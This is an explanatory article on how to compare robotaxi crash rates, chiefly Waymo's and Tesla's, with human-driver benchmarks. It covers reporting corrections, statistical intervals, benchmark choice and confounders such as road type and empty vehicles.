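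Another reason counting towed vehicles is misleading is that operators fetch an automated car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare. Deaths matter most but are too rare for most comparisons.

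Analysts can correct for unreported human crashes by adjusting either the human crash count or the autonomous vehicle count. Waymo raises the human count. If police records contain only 68% of injury crashes, dividing the recorded number by 0.68 gives the total. Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes this correction. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

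In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurers' institute IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduce the automated cars' crash count instead. They read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them to the police. They treated every "maybe" as a crash that would have been reported, which keeps the automated cars' count higher.

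The benchmark should also come from the same kind of road and the same place as the automated driving. Both studies leave out motorways. Waymo also weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. Suppose a city centre has six crashes per million miles and the suburbs have one. If people drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.0, but the benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles there is 5.0.

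A mismatch of units is easy to overlook. When two human drivers hit each other, the result is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. According to Waymo, US police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure makes an automated fleet's crash rate, relative to that of human drivers, look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

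### Working out the interval

Teoh and colleagues counted 64 police-reportable crashes in 49.957 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 in 221,992 million miles. The ratio of the two rates is:

(64 / 49.957) / (901,525 / 221,992) = 1.281 / 4.061 = 0.315

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. If the crashes are independent, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of:

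√(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the log ratio, so its endpoints are the ratio divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.278. The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which corresponds to a reduction of 60% to 75%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64 Waymo crashes, so more human data would hardly narrow the interval.

The result is much less certain for single cities. The intervals below use the exact Poisson method, which also works for small counts, and treat the human rate as known:

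| City | Waymo crashes | Expected at the local human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin result is not useful on its own. The expected crashes total 192, which gives an overall reduction of 67%, so it hardly matters here that Waymo and human drivers divide their miles differently between the cities.

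### The latest figures for Waymo

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with the human benchmark, whoever was at fault. The counts here are approximate, and the intervals again treat the benchmark as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
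|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The estimated reduction in crashes has been stable as the distance driven has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, reported 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

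Injury crashes at junctions are still far below the expected number, at 15 against 404. Front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below it, at 88 against 169, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues classified, Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times.

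A car that braked without cause would be hit from behind more often, so the rate of these crashes is the figure to check for unnecessary braking. Waymo's rate was 40% below the human rate, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. This result gives no sign that Waymo's braking causes extra crashes, though the average could hide some harm.

Insurance claims don't depend on crashes being reported to the police. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, counted third-party liability claims, in which someone else seeks compensation for damage or injury. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, but insurers' records are harder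 for outsiders to check.

### Tesla and other operators

US operators must report crashes but not miles driven, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Journalists have estimated the distance driven by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, and Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Human drivers would have about four minor collisions over that distance at Tesla's own figure of one per 229,000 miles, or 1.6 crashes at an NHTSA estimate of one per 500,000 miles.

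These ratios of roughly four and eight to one are weak evidence. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) points out that the NHTSA figure covers only crashes reported to the police. The figure also seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, since it is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla had about three such crashes. At the human rate for Austin in the same study, 3.48 per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 2.8 over the same distance.

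That doesn't clear Tesla either. US reporting thresholds rose in June 2025, so a larger share of its reported crashes may be serious enough for the police. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a vendor's summary of the federal data, counts 17 crashes by May 2026, all with a human safety monitor in the car. The monitors may have prevented more crashes. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) objects that Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders can't tell a system failure from a bus hitting a stationary robotaxi.

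The US reports do not cover robotaxis in China. Comparing a Chinese operator such as Baidu with human drivers would need its crash counts, the distance its vehicles drove, and the crash rate of human drivers in the same Chinese cities. American crash rates are not a valid substitute because traffic and reporting practices differ.

Because the distances driven are missing, Jang compares the mix of crash types. The data include 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 121 involved companies other than Waymo. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share than they do for human drivers. But the method can't show whether any operator is safer than human drivers, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category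 would have the same mix.

### Who chose the benchmark

Waymo's employees developed the human benchmark against which the company compares so well, and the choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, about five times the 1.27 used in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive.

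Waymo's approach is better in principle, since dense streets have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result depend on a model that few readers will check. A harsh test is to compare Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark, without correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower, but this is much less than Waymo's figure of 90%.

Waymo publishes its case list, distances and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is stronger support because it used a different method and still found a large reduction. It is not wholly independent, since the distances come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. The companies also write the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers judged. Jang found that 18 of 241 descriptions of injury crashes led to a "not reportable" verdict because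 they omitted the injury.

Another complaint is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it a "way too low" bar, in the words of a Streetsblog NYC headline (2026). Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The IIHS result still allows a rough comparison, because a rate 68% below the average is also lower than that of careful drivers unless theirs is less than about a third of the average. That is possible, but it would be a demanding standard.

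### Differences in roads, weather and passengers

Analysts point out in Quartz (2026) that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Some of the reduction, particularly in injuries, may therefore come from slower streets. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. The benchmark cities also have little snow, so the results do not cover driving in snow.

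Another difference is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. This reply is convincing, but it shows only that empty cars are unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

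Remote workers may deserve some of the credit for Waymo's crash rate, because its cars can ask them for advice in confusing situations. The company says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. That reasonably addresses whether the service is safe, but the crash rate still reflects the cars and remote workers together. An operator with the same software and fewer remote workers might have a higher crash rate.

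### What the counts leave out

Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count. Police databases also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same exclusion applies to human drivers. However, the comparison is fair only if robotaxis and people cause such crashes equally often, and robotaxis sometimes stop in places where a person would not. The federal reports can include these cases, so analysts should count them separately.

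Deaths remain hard to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 22 per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The company says it has still not driven far enough to report deaths separately.

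The totals also combine every software version since driverless service began. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so Waymo drove about 37% of its total in the following six months. Waymo argues that smaller portions would have too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers also pool versions of other safety systems. But if one release doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles, it would add only about seven crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

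### What a crash rate tells an engineer

Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 93, are strong evidence that the whole service rarely injures pedestrians. Individual detectors could still miss pedestrians often, because the lidar may find someone the camera model overlooks, or the planner may already have slowed the car for another reason. The seven crashes may not all be detection failures either, since some might involve people who ran into the side of a car that had detected them.

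A breakdown by crash type can suggest where to look. Front-to-rear crashes, for example, can point to a braking problem. To find the component at fault, engineers need the recordings from individual crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Engineers would learn more about the detector from when the car first detected the child, and what it did next, than from the fleet's crash rate.

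Crashes also happen too rarely for crash rates to show quickly whether an update is safe. Waymo's cars currently have about 0.26 crashes that injure a pedestrian per 10 million miles, so the company might replace a new detector before enough crashes had occurred to judge it.
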